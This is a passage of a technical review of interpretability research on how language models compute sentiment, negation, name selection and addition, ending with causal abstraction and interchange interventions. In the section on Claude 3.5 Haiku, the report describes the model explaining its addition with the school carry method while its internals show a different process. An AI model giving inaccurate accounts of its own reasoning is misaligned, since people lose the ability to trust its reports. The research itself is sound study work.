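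The late peaks result partly from the experiment's design. Hatua measured each patch by its effect on a probe, a simple classifier trained to read sentiment from the final layer. A patch in layer 11 changes the probe's input almost directly, while the effect of a patch in layer 5 passes through six more layers, which can weaken or compensate for it. We would therefore expect some late peaks whichever layers handle context. The middle layers contain no peak but still accounted for 39% of the total effect, compared with 46% for the last four layers and 15% for the first four. The probe may also pick up information that the model doesn't use.

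Many of the sentence pairs don't isolate context either. Some just replace "incredible" with "abysmal". The sarcasm pairs change "Perfect, amazing weather" to "Perfect, decent weather", but both versions are sarcastic, so the comparison measures the strength of the praise. The genre pairs are better because they change the context and keep the emotional word, as in "horror movie was haunting" and "romantic comedy was haunting". Their effect peaked in layer 2. GPT-2 could be adjusting the sentiment of "haunting" early, but "horror" and "romantic" also have sentiment of their own, which an early patch would carry over. The study therefore doesn't establish how GPT-2 handles "terrifying" in a review of a horror film.

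Hatua finds that 13 of the 15 features have the same three most important layers, and concludes that one shared mechanism handles most kinds of context. The overlap doesn't establish this, because each layer contains many heads and neurons, and two processes can rely most on the same layer without sharing any components. If the mechanism were shared, a single extra line of pseudocode might cover nearly all of these kinds of context.

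### How "not" changes an answer

*How Language Models Process Negation* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) traced negation in more detail, using factual questions. Six open models of about 7 billion parameters were given prompts such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is a". The models scored the right answer above a chosen wrong one, such as "frog", on only 45% to 58% of these prompts, compared with more than 90% without the negation. Adding "not" moved the logit difference between the two answers in the right direction in at least 95% of cases, but often by too little to change which answer scored higher.

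For Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers, the proposed mechanism works as follows:

1. In the early layers, attention heads copy information about "not" to the last token of "amphibian".
2. Around layer 14, attention heads carry a representation of "not an amphibian" to the end of the prompt.
3. MLPs in roughly layers 17 to 25 use it to raise the scores of words such as "mammal".
4. Around layer 17, other attention heads take a shortcut. They raise the score of "frog", which goes with "amphibian", as if "not" were absent.

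The evidence for the first step is that a simple classifier could predict from the vector at "amphibian" whether the prompt contained "not", with almost perfect accuracy by layer 4. This shows that the information reaches that vector, but not that the later steps get it from there.

Zhou and colleagues tested the second and fourth steps by intervention. At the end of the prompt, they let the heads in selected layers attend only to the first token and the current one, which stopped those heads from bringing in information from other tokens. Accuracy on negated prompts dropped sharply when they restricted layers around 14 and rose when they restricted layers around 17. Restricting every layer from 17 onwards raised Llama's accuracy from 50.5% to 67.8%. Nearly a third of the answers were still wrong, so the shortcut explains only part of the failure.

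Zhou and colleagues also tested whether the middle-layer heads build a representation of the opposite concept or merely suppress the original one. They used the logit lens, which compares the heads' output with the model's stored vector for each word. For "not gas" the output favoured "solid", and for "not in Asia" it favoured "America". In more than 80% of examples, another language model found a word related to the negated phrase among the ten most favoured words in at least one layer. It found the original concept among the most suppressed words in just over 30%. Zhou and colleagues conclude that models do both, but mainly build the opposite. The test is lenient, because one related word in any of nine layers is enough. The evidence about the MLPs is weaker still. In a manual check of about 20 examples, the researchers found interpretable features that promote the answer in only eight.

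### Building an opposite or falling back on a favourite

Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, find by contrast that models often give the same answer when a question is negated. They negated questions that a model had answered correctly, producing ones such as "What is not the capital of Spain?", and counted how often it repeated its answer. Across eight models, the rate was between 37% and 71%. It was 52% for GPT-5.6 Luna and 40% for Claude Sonnet 5, so recent commercial models make this error too.

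In Gemma 3-12B, patching showed that negation first affects the words that specify the kind of answer, such as "the capital of", in layers 8 to 11. In layers 22 to 25, the effect reaches the final token from these words and others. The direct path from "not" to the final token had almost no effect. The change at the final token was similar across questions, and subtracting the average change restored the original answer in up to 48.6% of cases.

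Some heads then attend less to "Spain", which weakens the retrieval of "Madrid". Others attend more to "the capital of", which keeps the answer a city. Finally, certain MLP neurons promote a particular candidate, such as "Paris". These neurons tend to promote the same candidates whatever the original answer was, so the model does not seem to have a step that means "any city except Madrid". This would explain why models repeat the original answer most often when it is also the candidate these neurons promote. This account also fits the cases where the model fails to change its answer, in which the same changes occur but are weaker. In one important head, attention to words like "Spain" fell from 36% to 9% when the model changed its answer, but only from 38% to 17% when it repeated the original.

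The two accounts may overlap. "Solid" could be an opposite that the model computes from "not gas", or it could be the model's default state of matter, and we can't distinguish these with the logit lens. Yoon and colleagues ran the better test, because they compared different original answers within the same category. But they asked for specific facts, whereas Zhou and colleagues asked for any member of a broad class, and a model might process these requests differently.

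*Interpreting Negation in GPT-2* (Al Mofael, Kuhn and colleagues, 2026) tests GPT-2 small on 12,000 pairs of affirmative and negated sentences and identifies a few influential attention heads in layers 4 to 6, especially 5.11 and 4.4. The paper's score is hard to interpret because it penalises the right response. It counts a failure when the same target word is less probable after the negated text than after the affirmative text, but a model that understands "Paris is not the capital of" should make "France" less likely. The reported failure rate of 100% on sentences about capitals means that GPT-2 lowered the probability every time. Ablating the heads raised the score on the study's own sentences but lowered it slightly on an outside benchmark, from 0.762 to 0.755. The heads affect the model's predictions on negated sentences, but it is unclear whether they help or hinder its handling of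 negation.

| Study | Model | Where "not" goes first | Where it affects the output | Components |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | Negated word, by layer 4 | Around layer 14 of 32 | Attention, then MLPs |
| Yoon and colleagues | Gemma 3-12B | Words for the kind of answer, layers 8–11 | Layers 22–25, with further changes later | Attention, then attention and MLPs |
| Al Mofael and colleagues | GPT-2 small | Unknown | Layers 4–6 of 12 | Attention heads |
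| Hatua | GPT-2 small | Unknown | Layer 11 (the last of 12) | Whole layers only |

The three studies that measured next-word predictions all found the important transfer in the middle layers. Only Hatua, who used a probe, found the peak for negation at the end of the network, which makes it more likely that the probe caused the difference. Both studies of larger models also found that "not" combines with other words before it influences the answer, and that MLPs help produce the alternative. None of the three studies is about sentiment, so applying their results to "not good" is an extrapolation. However, the flips that Tigges and colleagues saw at negated words fit the first step in Llama.

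A model must also work out which words "not" applies to, such as only "cheap" in "not cheap but good". In *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning*, Yanaka and Yamamoto (2026) looked for vectors that represent this skill in GPT-J-6B and Qwen3-4B. They extracted a vector while the model worked through ten solved examples, then inserted it into a prompt with no examples. The best vectors recovered about 90% of the correct answers in GPT-J and 80% in Qwen when the task was to find the negating word, but between 0% and 50% when it was to identify the words being negated. The second task may be harder partly because its answers are usually several words long. Even so, the evidence that models detect "not" is much stronger than the evidence that they represent which words it applies to in a form researchers can isolate.

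### Rewriting a review with the opposite sentiment

A model can also change sentiment because the prompt requires it. Nguyen, Schlötterer and Seifert (2026), in *How Do LLMs Generate Contrastive Sentiments?*, used prompts such as "Positive: This movie is good. Negative: This movie is", where the next word should be "bad". They found two mechanisms in GPT-2 that compete at the final token.

One mechanism preserves the original word, with heads 10.1 and 10.4 attending to "good" and raising its score relative to "bad". The other mechanism transforms the word. Head 7.5 brings the label "Negative" to the final token, where the MLPs in layers 8 and 9 respond to it. Heads 9.7 and 10.7 bring in information about "good", and the combined effect favours "bad".

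Heads 7.5, 10.1 and 10.4 also belong to the circuit for the film template. A second team found them in a different task, which suggests that they have a fairly general role in sentiment. The finding also shows a limit of the original description, because reading the emotional word directly gives the wrong answer when the task is to reverse its sentiment.

Nguyen and colleagues tested both mechanisms by scaling the value vector that a head takes from one token. Amplifying what head 7.5 takes from "Negative" increased both the logit difference in favour of "bad" and the share of prompts the model got right. Reversing the sign of what head 10.1 takes from "good" had the same effect. Making the opposite change to either head made the results worse, as expected from the description. Changing both heads in the helpful direction worked no better than amplifying 7.5 alone, so their effects aren't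 additive.

They then gave GPT-2 real sentences from film reviews and had it write the opposite version of each in full. Amplifying 7.5 raised the share of successful reversals from under 50% to over 90%, while the amount of editing changed by less than 10%. They could not test 10.1 here because the emotional word's position varied between sentences.

The multipliers went up to 1,024, far beyond anything the model would produce itself. Such experiments show which way a head pushes the answer, but are less informative about how much it normally contributes. The logit difference also doesn't show whether head 10.1 copies the word "good" or a more general positive sentiment, since either would favour "good" over "bad".

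When the prompt ends with "This movie is not", the correct next word becomes "good". The preserving heads then help, because "not" already reverses the meaning and the model can copy the original word. Nguyen and colleagues found similar competing mechanisms in Pythia-410M and Llama-3.2-1B, although attention seems to do more of the transforming in those models.

### Valence in newer models

Recent studies often use the broader term valence, meaning how good or bad something is. In *Negative Before Positive*, Venkatesh (2026) gave three small Llama and Qwen models sentences about being accepted by a PhD programme, being rejected by it, or just receiving an email about it. Patching the good news into the neutral sentence had its strongest effect 53% to 66% of the way through the layers, while patching in the bad news had its strongest effect at 14% to 27%. If positive and negative sentiment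 really emerged at such different depths, a single lookup step would be too simple to describe the computation.

This is hard to judge from Venkatesh's measure, which compares the probabilities of positive words such as "congratulations" with those of six supposedly negative ones: "okay", "noted", "fine", "ordinary", "received" and "sorry". Only "sorry" is clearly negative, so the score mostly distinguishes enthusiastic replies from flat ones. The models did respond to the outcome as well as the topic, since good and bad news moved the score in opposite directions for 69% to 85% of the sentence pairs.

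Other work steers models by adding a valence or emotion direction to the residual stream. *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence* (2026) starts with the difference between the average activations for positive and negative passages. It then removes the ten directions along which neutral passages vary most, to reduce unrelated information. It uses the highest steering strength at which the text stays coherent and its valence visibly shifts. This is a sensible way to set up later experiments, but the shift isn't independent evidence for the direction, because the strength was chosen partly to produce it.

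*Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that steering towards joy and towards anger produced texts that three raters separated cleanly by valence. The joyful texts were fairly coherent, scoring 8.45 on a ten-point scale, but the angry texts were incoherent and very profane. The paper suggests that the anger direction may push activations into regions the model never normally reaches. *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026) reports that emotion steering works in the expected direction in all nine models it tested, from GPT-2 to Llama-3.2-3B. Venkatesh also cites Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), who found emotion representations that influence behaviour in a much larger model, Claude Sonnet 4.5.

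These results make it likely that many models have a variable for sentiment or something close to it. But in steering, researchers add a direction to the model's activations and observe the output. This does not identify the components that normally compute the variable or those that revise it after "not", so it reveals little about the steps of the algorithm.

### Revised pseudocode

Covering these cases expands the description from three steps to thirteen lines. Below, "tested" means researchers changed the relevant part or variable in a sentiment task and the output changed as predicted. "Partly tested" means the evidence is observational, indirect or from a different task. "Guessed" means the line fills a gap between experiments. Head and layer numbers refer to GPT-2 small. The tests of different lines used different prompts and sometimes different models, so nobody has tested all thirteen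 lines together.

"Revise" in lines 4 and 5 is the vaguest term in the algorithm. It could mean reversing the sentiment, weakening it or replacing it with a default, and studies of negation disagree about which best describes what models do. Line 9 runs at the last token because the model can't correct the sentiment of "Great" until it has processed "another meeting".

```
At each emotional word w:
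 1  s[w] = sentiment of w, from its embedding         TESTED
 2  if "not" came earlier, bring that information
    to w                                              PARTLY TESTED
 3  check whether "not" applies to w                  GUESSED
 4  if it does, revise s[w]                           PARTLY TESTED
 5  if the topic changes what w implies
    ("horror ... terrifying"), revise s[w]            GUESSED

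At a later neutral token n ("movie", a comma):
 6  s[n] = sentiment brought from earlier words       TESTED

At the last token:
 7  read s[w] and s[n]                                TESTED
 8  combine them into one value v                     GUESSED
 9  if the words after w suggest sarcasm, reverse v   GUESSED
10  if the prompt asks for a given sentiment,
    bring its label here (head 7.5)                   TESTED
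11  use the label to change v (MLPs 8 and 9)          PARTLY TESTED
12  raise the scores of words that match v            TESTED
13  also raise the score of the original word
    (head 10.1)                                       TESTED
```

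## Algorithms found for other tasks

The sentiment description does not explain how the model combines the adjective with the verb. Researchers can write the equivalent step as a formula for a small transformer trained only to add numbers. They also have a fairly full account of how GPT-2 small picks the right name to end a sentence. But when language models trained on ordinary text do addition, some studies find a single algorithm and others find thousands of neurons that each follow a narrow rule.

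### Modular addition

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer on modular addition, in which counting starts again from zero at a fixed number, as on a clock. This number, the modulus, was 113, so there were only 12,769 possible pairs of inputs. They trained the network on 30% of these pairs. It soon memorised them, but it took about 10,000 passes through the training data to answer nearly all the other pairs correctly. Researchers call this delayed jump in accuracy grokking.

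The network places numbers on a circle. For a frequency $k$, the number $a$ sits at the angle $wa$, where $w = 2\pi k/113$. Adding two numbers means adding their angles, and a full turn takes care of the modulus. The network works with the cosines and sines of the angles:

$$\cos(w(a+b)) = \cos(wa)\cos(wb) - \sin(wa)\sin(wb)$$

$$\sin(w(a+b)) = \sin(wa)\cos(wb) + \cos(wa)\sin(wb)$$

The embeddings supply the values on the right, and the attention heads and MLP combine them into the values on the left. The network then scores every candidate answer $c$:

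$$\cos(w(a+b-c)) = \cos(w(a+b))\cos(wc) + \sin(w(a+b))\sin(wc)$$

This score is 1 when $c$ is the right answer and lower for every other candidate. Since $\cos(wc)$ and $\sin(wc)$ are constants for each candidate, a fixed weight matrix can compute the score. The network adds the scores from several frequencies and picks the candidate with the highest total.

Take 5 + 4 with a modulus of 7, where the answer is 2. Each unit is a seventh of a turn, or 51.4 degrees. At frequency 1, the number 5 sits at 257.1 degrees and 4 at 205.7 degrees, so

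$$\cos(w(a+b)) = (-0.223)(-0.901) - (-0.975)(-0.434) = -0.22$$

$$\sin(w(a+b)) = (-0.975)(-0.901) + (-0.223)(-0.434) = 0.97$$

These are the cosine and sine of 102.9 degrees, the position of the number 2. The scores for all seven candidates are:

| Candidate | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency 1 | −0.22 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 |
| Frequency 2 | −0.90 | −0.22 | 1.00 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
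| Total | −1.12 | 0.40 | 2.00 | 0.40 | −1.12 | −0.28 | −0.28 |

With one frequency, the right answer scores 0.38 higher than the closest wrong answers. With two, the gap grows to 1.60, because wrong answers that score well at one frequency tend to score badly at the other. With a modulus of 113, the gap from a single frequency would be only about 0.0015, which a little noise could erase. The trained network uses five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

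A weighted sum of the five cosine scores explains 95% of the variation in the network's logits across all inputs and candidates. Nanda and colleagues also replaced the activations of 433 of the 512 MLP neurons with simple trigonometric formulas. This raised the loss, the measure of error that training minimises, by only 3% and did not change accuracy. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the logits raised the loss sharply, and removing everything except the five frequencies lowered it by 70%.

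This evidence is much stronger than the evidence for the sentiment algorithm. The formula predicts a score for every possible answer to every possible input, whereas the sentiment description predicts only which way an intervention should move the answer. The small domain makes the formula easier to check, since anyone can run all 12,769 inputs, and it also makes such models good subjects for formal proofs.

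Another network trained on the same task may work differently from the one described. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reviews earlier work in which different training settings produced qualitatively different mechanisms, and proposes a more abstract algorithm that covers them.

### Choosing the right name

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, studied a task in ordinary English. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", GPT-2 small should continue with "Mary", the indirect object. They propose that the model follows three steps:

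1. Identify all the names so far (Mary, John, John).
2. Remove any name that appears more than once (John).
3. Output the name that is left (Mary).

In 100,000 sentences built from 15 templates, the model scored the right name above the other name 99.3% of the time, with an average logit difference of 3.56. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports an accuracy of about 80% for the same model, probably because it counts an answer as correct only if the right name outscores every other token.

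Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output with path patching, as Tigges and colleagues later did for sentiment. They found 26 attention heads in seven classes:

| Class | Active at | Attends to | Role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token heads | Word after the first "John" | First "John" | Record which word came before |
| Duplicate-token heads | Second "John" | First "John" | Signal that the name is a repeat |
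| Induction heads | Second "John" | Word after the first "John" | Send a similar signal by another route |
| S-inhibition heads | Final "to" | Second "John" | Steer the name movers away from "John" |
| Name movers | Final "to" | "Mary" | Raise the score of the name they attend to |
| Negative name movers | Final "to" | "Mary" | Lower the score of the name they attend to |
| Backup name movers | Final "to" | Varies | Replace the name movers if these fail |

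The "S" in "S-inhibition" stands for the subject, here John. The heads match the three steps only roughly, because no head compiles a list of names. The model detects the repeated name and turns attention away from it, which leaves "Mary" as the name to copy. The heads mostly pass along the position where the repeated name first appeared and, to a lesser extent, the name itself.

To measure how much of the behaviour this circuit recovers, the team replaced the output of every other attention head with its average over similar sentences containing three unrelated names. The logit difference fell by 0.46, leaving 87% of the original 3.56. The team left the MLPs intact, so the heads recovered this 87% with the MLPs' help. The model could not do the task without any MLPs after the first layer, and the team did not establish what those MLPs contribute.

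The circuit also contains redundancy that a simple ablation would miss. When the team removed all the name movers, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because the eight backup heads took over. In a harder test, the team removed the same heads from both the circuit and the full model to check whether the two still behaved alike. They did for random choices of heads and for whole classes of heads. But a search for the worst case found sets of heads whose removal opened a gap of up to 3.09 between the circuit and the model, almost as large as the model's original logit difference. The circuit must therefore be missing components that can do the task when others are removed.

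The three-step rule also suggests that the model should fail when both names appear twice, because looking for the repeated name no longer helps. When the team inserted a sentence that mentions Mary again, such as one about her having a good day, GPT-2 small preferred the wrong name 23% of the time, compared with 0.7% normally. Adding a third "John" instead did not cause more errors, so the extra sentence alone does not explain the increase. This is good evidence for the rule because the prediction could have failed. But the rule removes both names here, and the model still preferred the right one 77% of the time, so it must also use other information.

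### Addition with circles

Language models also learn to add without being trained specifically for it. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) looked for the circular method in three models of 6 to 8 billion parameters, using sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J answered 80.5% of the sums correctly, Pythia-6.9B 77.2% and Llama-3.1-8B 98.0%.

They describe the representation of a number $a$ as a helix. It combines the size of the number with its position on four circles, which repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers:

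$$\left[a,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T}\right] \quad \text{for } T = 2, 5, 10, 100$$

To test this, they took sums with the wrong first number and patched in a vector for the right one. In GPT-J, the full vector raised the right answer's logit by 8.34, a reconstruction from the nine helix values raised it by 7.21, and one from nine PCA components raised it by 6.13. The helix therefore captures most of what addition uses. PCA did better than the helix for multiplication, division and solving a simple equation, so the models probably store other information about numbers too.

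In GPT-J, the proposed algorithm has four steps:

1. The model represents $a$ and $b$ as helices at their own tokens.
2. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy both helices to the last token.
3. MLPs 14 to 18 combine them into the helix for $a + b$.
4. MLPs 19 to 27 turn this helix into scores for the possible answers.

For 36 + 59, each unit is 36 degrees on the circle that repeats every 10. The last digits, 6 and 9, are at 216 and 324 degrees. These add up to 540 degrees, which is the same position as 180 degrees and corresponds to 5. On the circle that repeats every 100, each unit is 3.6 degrees, and the angles for 36 and 59 add up to 342 degrees, which corresponds to 95. An error of 10 degrees would shift the reading on this circle by almost three, but it would not change the last digit read from the circle that repeats every 10. The linear value and the circle that repeats every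 100 give the approximate sum, which the circles with shorter periods make exact.

The third step is the least certain. Like Nanda and colleagues, Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate how the network multiplies the cosines and sines. They showed that certain MLPs read the helices for $a$ and $b$ and write something close to the helix for $a + b$, but they did not find the operations in between. The helix for the sum also had less effect in Llama than in the other two models. They acknowledge that a model may use other methods at the same time.

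### Addition with many rules

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) had already reached a seemingly opposite conclusion. They studied the four basic arithmetic operations in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and two Llama 3 models, and concluded that the models use a "bag of heuristics", many narrow rules whose effects add up.

In Llama-3-8B, one circuit accounts for 96% of the model's performance, averaged over the four arithmetic operations. A few attention heads bring the numbers and the operator to the last token, and MLPs in the second half of the network produce the answer. Each operation needs only about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%.

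The team then looked at which inputs activate each neuron. For 226 − 68, one active neuron responds to subtractions with results between 150 and 180 and raises the scores of numbers in that range. Other neurons respond when a number is even, when the result has a certain remainder, or when the two numbers are equal. Each rule raises the right answer's score only slightly. An automatic procedure assigned 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation to at least one such rule.

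To check that the rules matter, the team switched off all the neurons assigned to one rule at a time. Accuracy on sums where the rule applied fell by an average of 29 points from 95%, and it generally fell less on other sums. Switching off neurons from several rules that applied to the same sum reduced accuracy much more. The rules therefore predict fairly well which neurons a given sum needs.

The classification is weaker evidence because the researchers chose the categories by looking at the neurons. They counted a neuron as following a rule if the inputs that activated it overlapped with the rule's inputs by more than 60%, and they could count one neuron as following several rules.

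The model also had more applicable neurons, on average, for sums it got wrong than for sums it got right, so a shortage of rules did not cause its errors. But for the sums it got wrong, these neurons together boosted the correct answer slightly less.

The rules developed gradually. In Pythia-6.9B, Nikankin and colleagues found many of the final rules in the earliest version of the model that could do arithmetic well, and they saw no sign that the rules had replaced another mechanism later in training. The small network for modular addition, by contrast, first memorised answers, then built the circular algorithm alongside them, and finally dropped the memorised answers.

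### 36 + 59 in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from Anthropic. They used attribution graphs, which trace how learned features of the input contribute to an answer. For 36 + 59, the graph contains two parallel paths:

- The approximate path combines features for "near 36" and "near 60" into "the sum is near 92".
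- The exact path combines "ends in 6" and "ends in 9" into "the sum ends in 5".

The only number near 92 that ends in 5 is 95. This method needs no separate step for carrying the 1, because the estimate already includes it. The estimate only has to be closer to 95 than to 85 or 105.

When the researchers asked Claude how it got the answer, it described the method taught in school: add 6 and 9, carry the 1, then add the tens. The graph for this longer conversation showed the same two paths and no sign of the school method. Lindsey and colleagues point out that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training data, but learned to do addition through a separate process. A model's explanation of how it got an answer is therefore poor evidence of the algorithm it used, even when the answer is right and the explanation describes a valid method.

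The exact path works like a memorised table for single digits, but the model also uses it outside written sums. The feature for "6 plus 9" became active in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the model had to predict the year. The first volume appeared in 1960, so the year of volume 36 is 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the team replaced this feature with the one for "9 plus 9", the prediction changed from 1995 to 1998. This intervention is stronger evidence for the exact path than the graph alone, because the graph describes a simplified replacement for the model. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from such graphs for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose their published examples from the successes.

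### One algorithm or many rules

The studies differ in what they describe and in the inputs they cover. A 2026 study in the table connects the circles with individual neurons.

| Study | Main model | Inputs | Units described |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kantamneni and Tegmark | GPT-J | Sums of numbers from 0 to 99 | Circles in the residual stream |
| Nikankin and colleagues | Llama-3-8B | Four operations, numbers up to 1,000 | Single neurons |
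| Lindsey and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Two-digit sums | Learned features |
| Feucht and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | Sums, months, weekdays and hours | Single neurons and circles |

The choice of model can't explain the whole disagreement, since the first two studies both covered GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B. But the findings of those two studies overlap more than their titles suggest. A neuron that responds whenever a sum is a multiple of 5 follows a narrow rule, but we would also expect this response from a neuron that reads a circle repeating every 5 numbers. Claude's two paths also fit both accounts, since the last digit is a position on the circle that repeats every 10 and "near 92" is a rule about a range.

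In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) tested this connection by asking Llama-3.1-8B questions such as "What month is six months after August?" The model first computes 6 + 8 = 14 with the same mechanism it uses for ordinary sums, and later layers convert 14 to February. It does this even though it represents months on a circle of 12 and could simply move six places around it.

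When the team copied this intermediate value from the question about August into an unrelated addition problem, the model tended to answer 14, or sometimes 114. Across all the month questions, it gave the predicted sum, or that sum plus 100, more than 60% of the time, and it never answered with a month. Rules specific to months would not produce this result, which suggests that a shared variable holds the sum.

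Much of the addition takes place in 28 neurons in layer 18, about 0.2% of the neurons in that layer's MLP. Removing them lowered accuracy on ordinary sums from 95% to 24%. Keeping them while removing the rest of that MLP left accuracy at 86%. The neurons form groups that respond to sums in cycles of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. On questions about hours, for instance, one neuron in the cycle-of-5 group responds when the starting hour is a multiple of five and the number of hours to add is one more than a multiple of five.

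On its own, this neuron looks like one of the narrow rules. But each neuron also pushes the residual stream in a direction on its group's circle, and together these pushes point to the position of the right answer. At least in this layer, the rules are therefore parts of the circular algorithm, and the two accounts describe the same computation at different levels.

The same neurons may partly explain the missing multiplication step. Each MLP neuron in Llama multiplies two readings of the residual stream. In the questions about months, weekdays and hours, about 17 of the 28 neurons take one reading mainly from the starting point and the other from the number to add. This is a natural way to compute the products in the trigonometric formulas. In ordinary sums, however, both readings depend on both numbers, so it is still not fully clear how the model does the multiplication there.

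These results don't show that circles explain every rule. Nikankin and colleagues found thousands of important neurons across half the network, whereas Feucht and colleagues explained 28 in one layer and did not study how later layers turn 14 into February. Rules such as "both numbers are the same" have no obvious place in the circular method. Changing the circles controlled the model's answer only at ten times their normal strength, which suggests that other information also contributes.

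Other recent work shows that the rules are at least not tied to one way of writing a problem. Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, compared written sums, word problems and Python code in three Llama 3 models, and found a compact set of neurons that matter in all three formats. When a model solved a problem in one format but failed in another, copying these neurons' activations from the successful run corrected more than 97% of the failures in addition and subtraction. The overlap is convincing, but the repair is weaker evidence because the copied activations came from layers where the answer is already present, so copying them may simply have transferred the answer.

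Part of the disagreement is about what counts as an algorithm. Nikankin and colleagues contrast the rules they found with a procedure that would always give the right answer. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) instead treats the circular mechanism in Llama-3.1-8B as a general algorithm, and argues that it justifies trusting the model on new sums. This report defines an algorithm as a list of variables and steps, so the mechanism counts as one, although it is approximate. But that doesn't justify trusting the model beyond the inputs tested, because the experiments on open models used numbers short enough to fit in one token.

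Models may need a different method to add longer numbers. If a model produces the answer a few digits at a time, it has to know about a carry from digits it hasn't written yet. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) objects that the addition circuits found so far leave out carrying, and questions whether models really use them. The objection is weaker for short sums, where an estimate of the size can replace the carry. For ten-digit sums, *Close enough?* (2026) describes an account in which models track a carry internally, but noise sometimes pushes it over a boundary and makes a digit wrong by one.

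Training also affects which algorithm a model learns. *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (2026) reports that a small transformer trained on multiplication learns to compute an explicit carry when a space precedes each digit of the answer. According to the paper, this is consistent with the narrow rules found in large models, because their training data never required them to carry systematically. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) trained models on addition from scratch and found that the way the tokenizer split the numbers determined whether circular representations appeared. When each number was a single token, several strategies worked, and the training procedure affected which representation emerged.

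A single model may also use more than one method. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) found that rules of thumb predict how models compare quantities given in different units, but acknowledges that exact computation may exist alongside them and that its tests can't identify a unique algorithm. When adding, a model might likewise use the circles for 36 + 59 and a memorized answer for 50 + 50, and an average over thousands of sums would not reveal the difference.

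## Testing a description by intervening on the model

Two algorithms can give the same answer on every prompt but different answers when someone changes an intermediate value. A researcher can make the corresponding change in the model and see which algorithm's answer matches the model's.

To get such predictions, researchers write the algorithm as a causal model, a list of variables with a rule for computing each one from the others. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) points out that any program can be written this way. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) calls the approach "what-then-where", because researchers first propose an algorithm and then look for its variables in the network.

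### The sentiment algorithm as a causal model

The film template needs four variables. Let $a$ and $v$ be the sentiment of the adjective and the verb, each +1 or −1. Let $s$ be the sentiment stored at the second "movie", and $d$ the logit difference between "great" and "terrible":

$$s = \frac{a+v}{2} \qquad\qquad d = w_a a + w_v v + w_s s$$

Tigges and colleagues did not determine how the model combines the two words, so the average and the weighted sum are guesses. A proper test would estimate the weights on some prompts and check them on others.

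The next step is to match the variables with parts of GPT-2 small. The values along the sentiment direction at the adjective and the verb correspond to $a$ and $v$. The output of heads 6.4, 7.1 and 7.5 at "movie" corresponds to $s$.

The table below gives the algorithm's predictions when all three weights are 1. The prompt is positive, and the replacement values come from a negative prompt.

| Change | $a$ | $v$ | $s$ | $d$ |
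|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | +1 | +1 | +1 | +3 |
| Replace $s$ only | +1 | +1 | −1 | +1 |
| Replace $a$ only and let $s$ respond | −1 | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| Replace $a$ and $v$ but hold $s$ | −1 | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| Replace $a$ and $v$ and let $s$ respond | −1 | −1 | −1 | −3 |

If an algorithm has no storage step, replacing $s$ should have no effect. If it uses only the adjective, replacing $a$ should reverse the answer completely. All three algorithms choose the same word on unaltered prompts. Replacing $a$ alone creates a mixture that never occurs in the template.

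### Causal abstraction

Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, develop a general theory of when an algorithm correctly simplifies a network. Let $\mathcal{L}$ be the network, $\mathcal{H}$ the algorithm, and $\tau$ a translation from the network's activations to the algorithm's variables. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if, for every input $x$ and every intervention that sets some activations $I$ to values $i$,

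$$\tau\big(\mathcal{L}_{I \leftarrow i}(x)\big) = \mathcal{H}_{\tau(I \leftarrow i)}\big(\tau(x)\big)$$

On the left, the researcher changes the network, runs it and translates the result. On the right, the researcher translates the input and the change, then runs the algorithm. The two sides must give the same values. In the film template, replacing the three heads' output at "movie" must have the same effect on the answer as setting $s$ to −1 in the algorithm.

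Researchers use activations that the network itself produces, because most arbitrary activations don't correspond to any value of a variable in the algorithm. An interchange intervention is activation patching that uses an explicit algorithm to predict the result. Researchers run the network on a source input and copy the activations matched to a variable into a run on a base input. They then make the same exchange in the algorithm and compare the network's output with the algorithm's.

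Interchange-intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of these exchanges on which the network and the algorithm agree:

$$\text{IIA} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{(b,\,s)} \mathbb{1}\big[\text{network's output after the swap} = \text{algorithm's output after the swap}\big]$$

The sum runs over $N$ pairs of a base $b$ and a source $s$, and the bracket equals 1 when the outputs agree and 0 otherwise.

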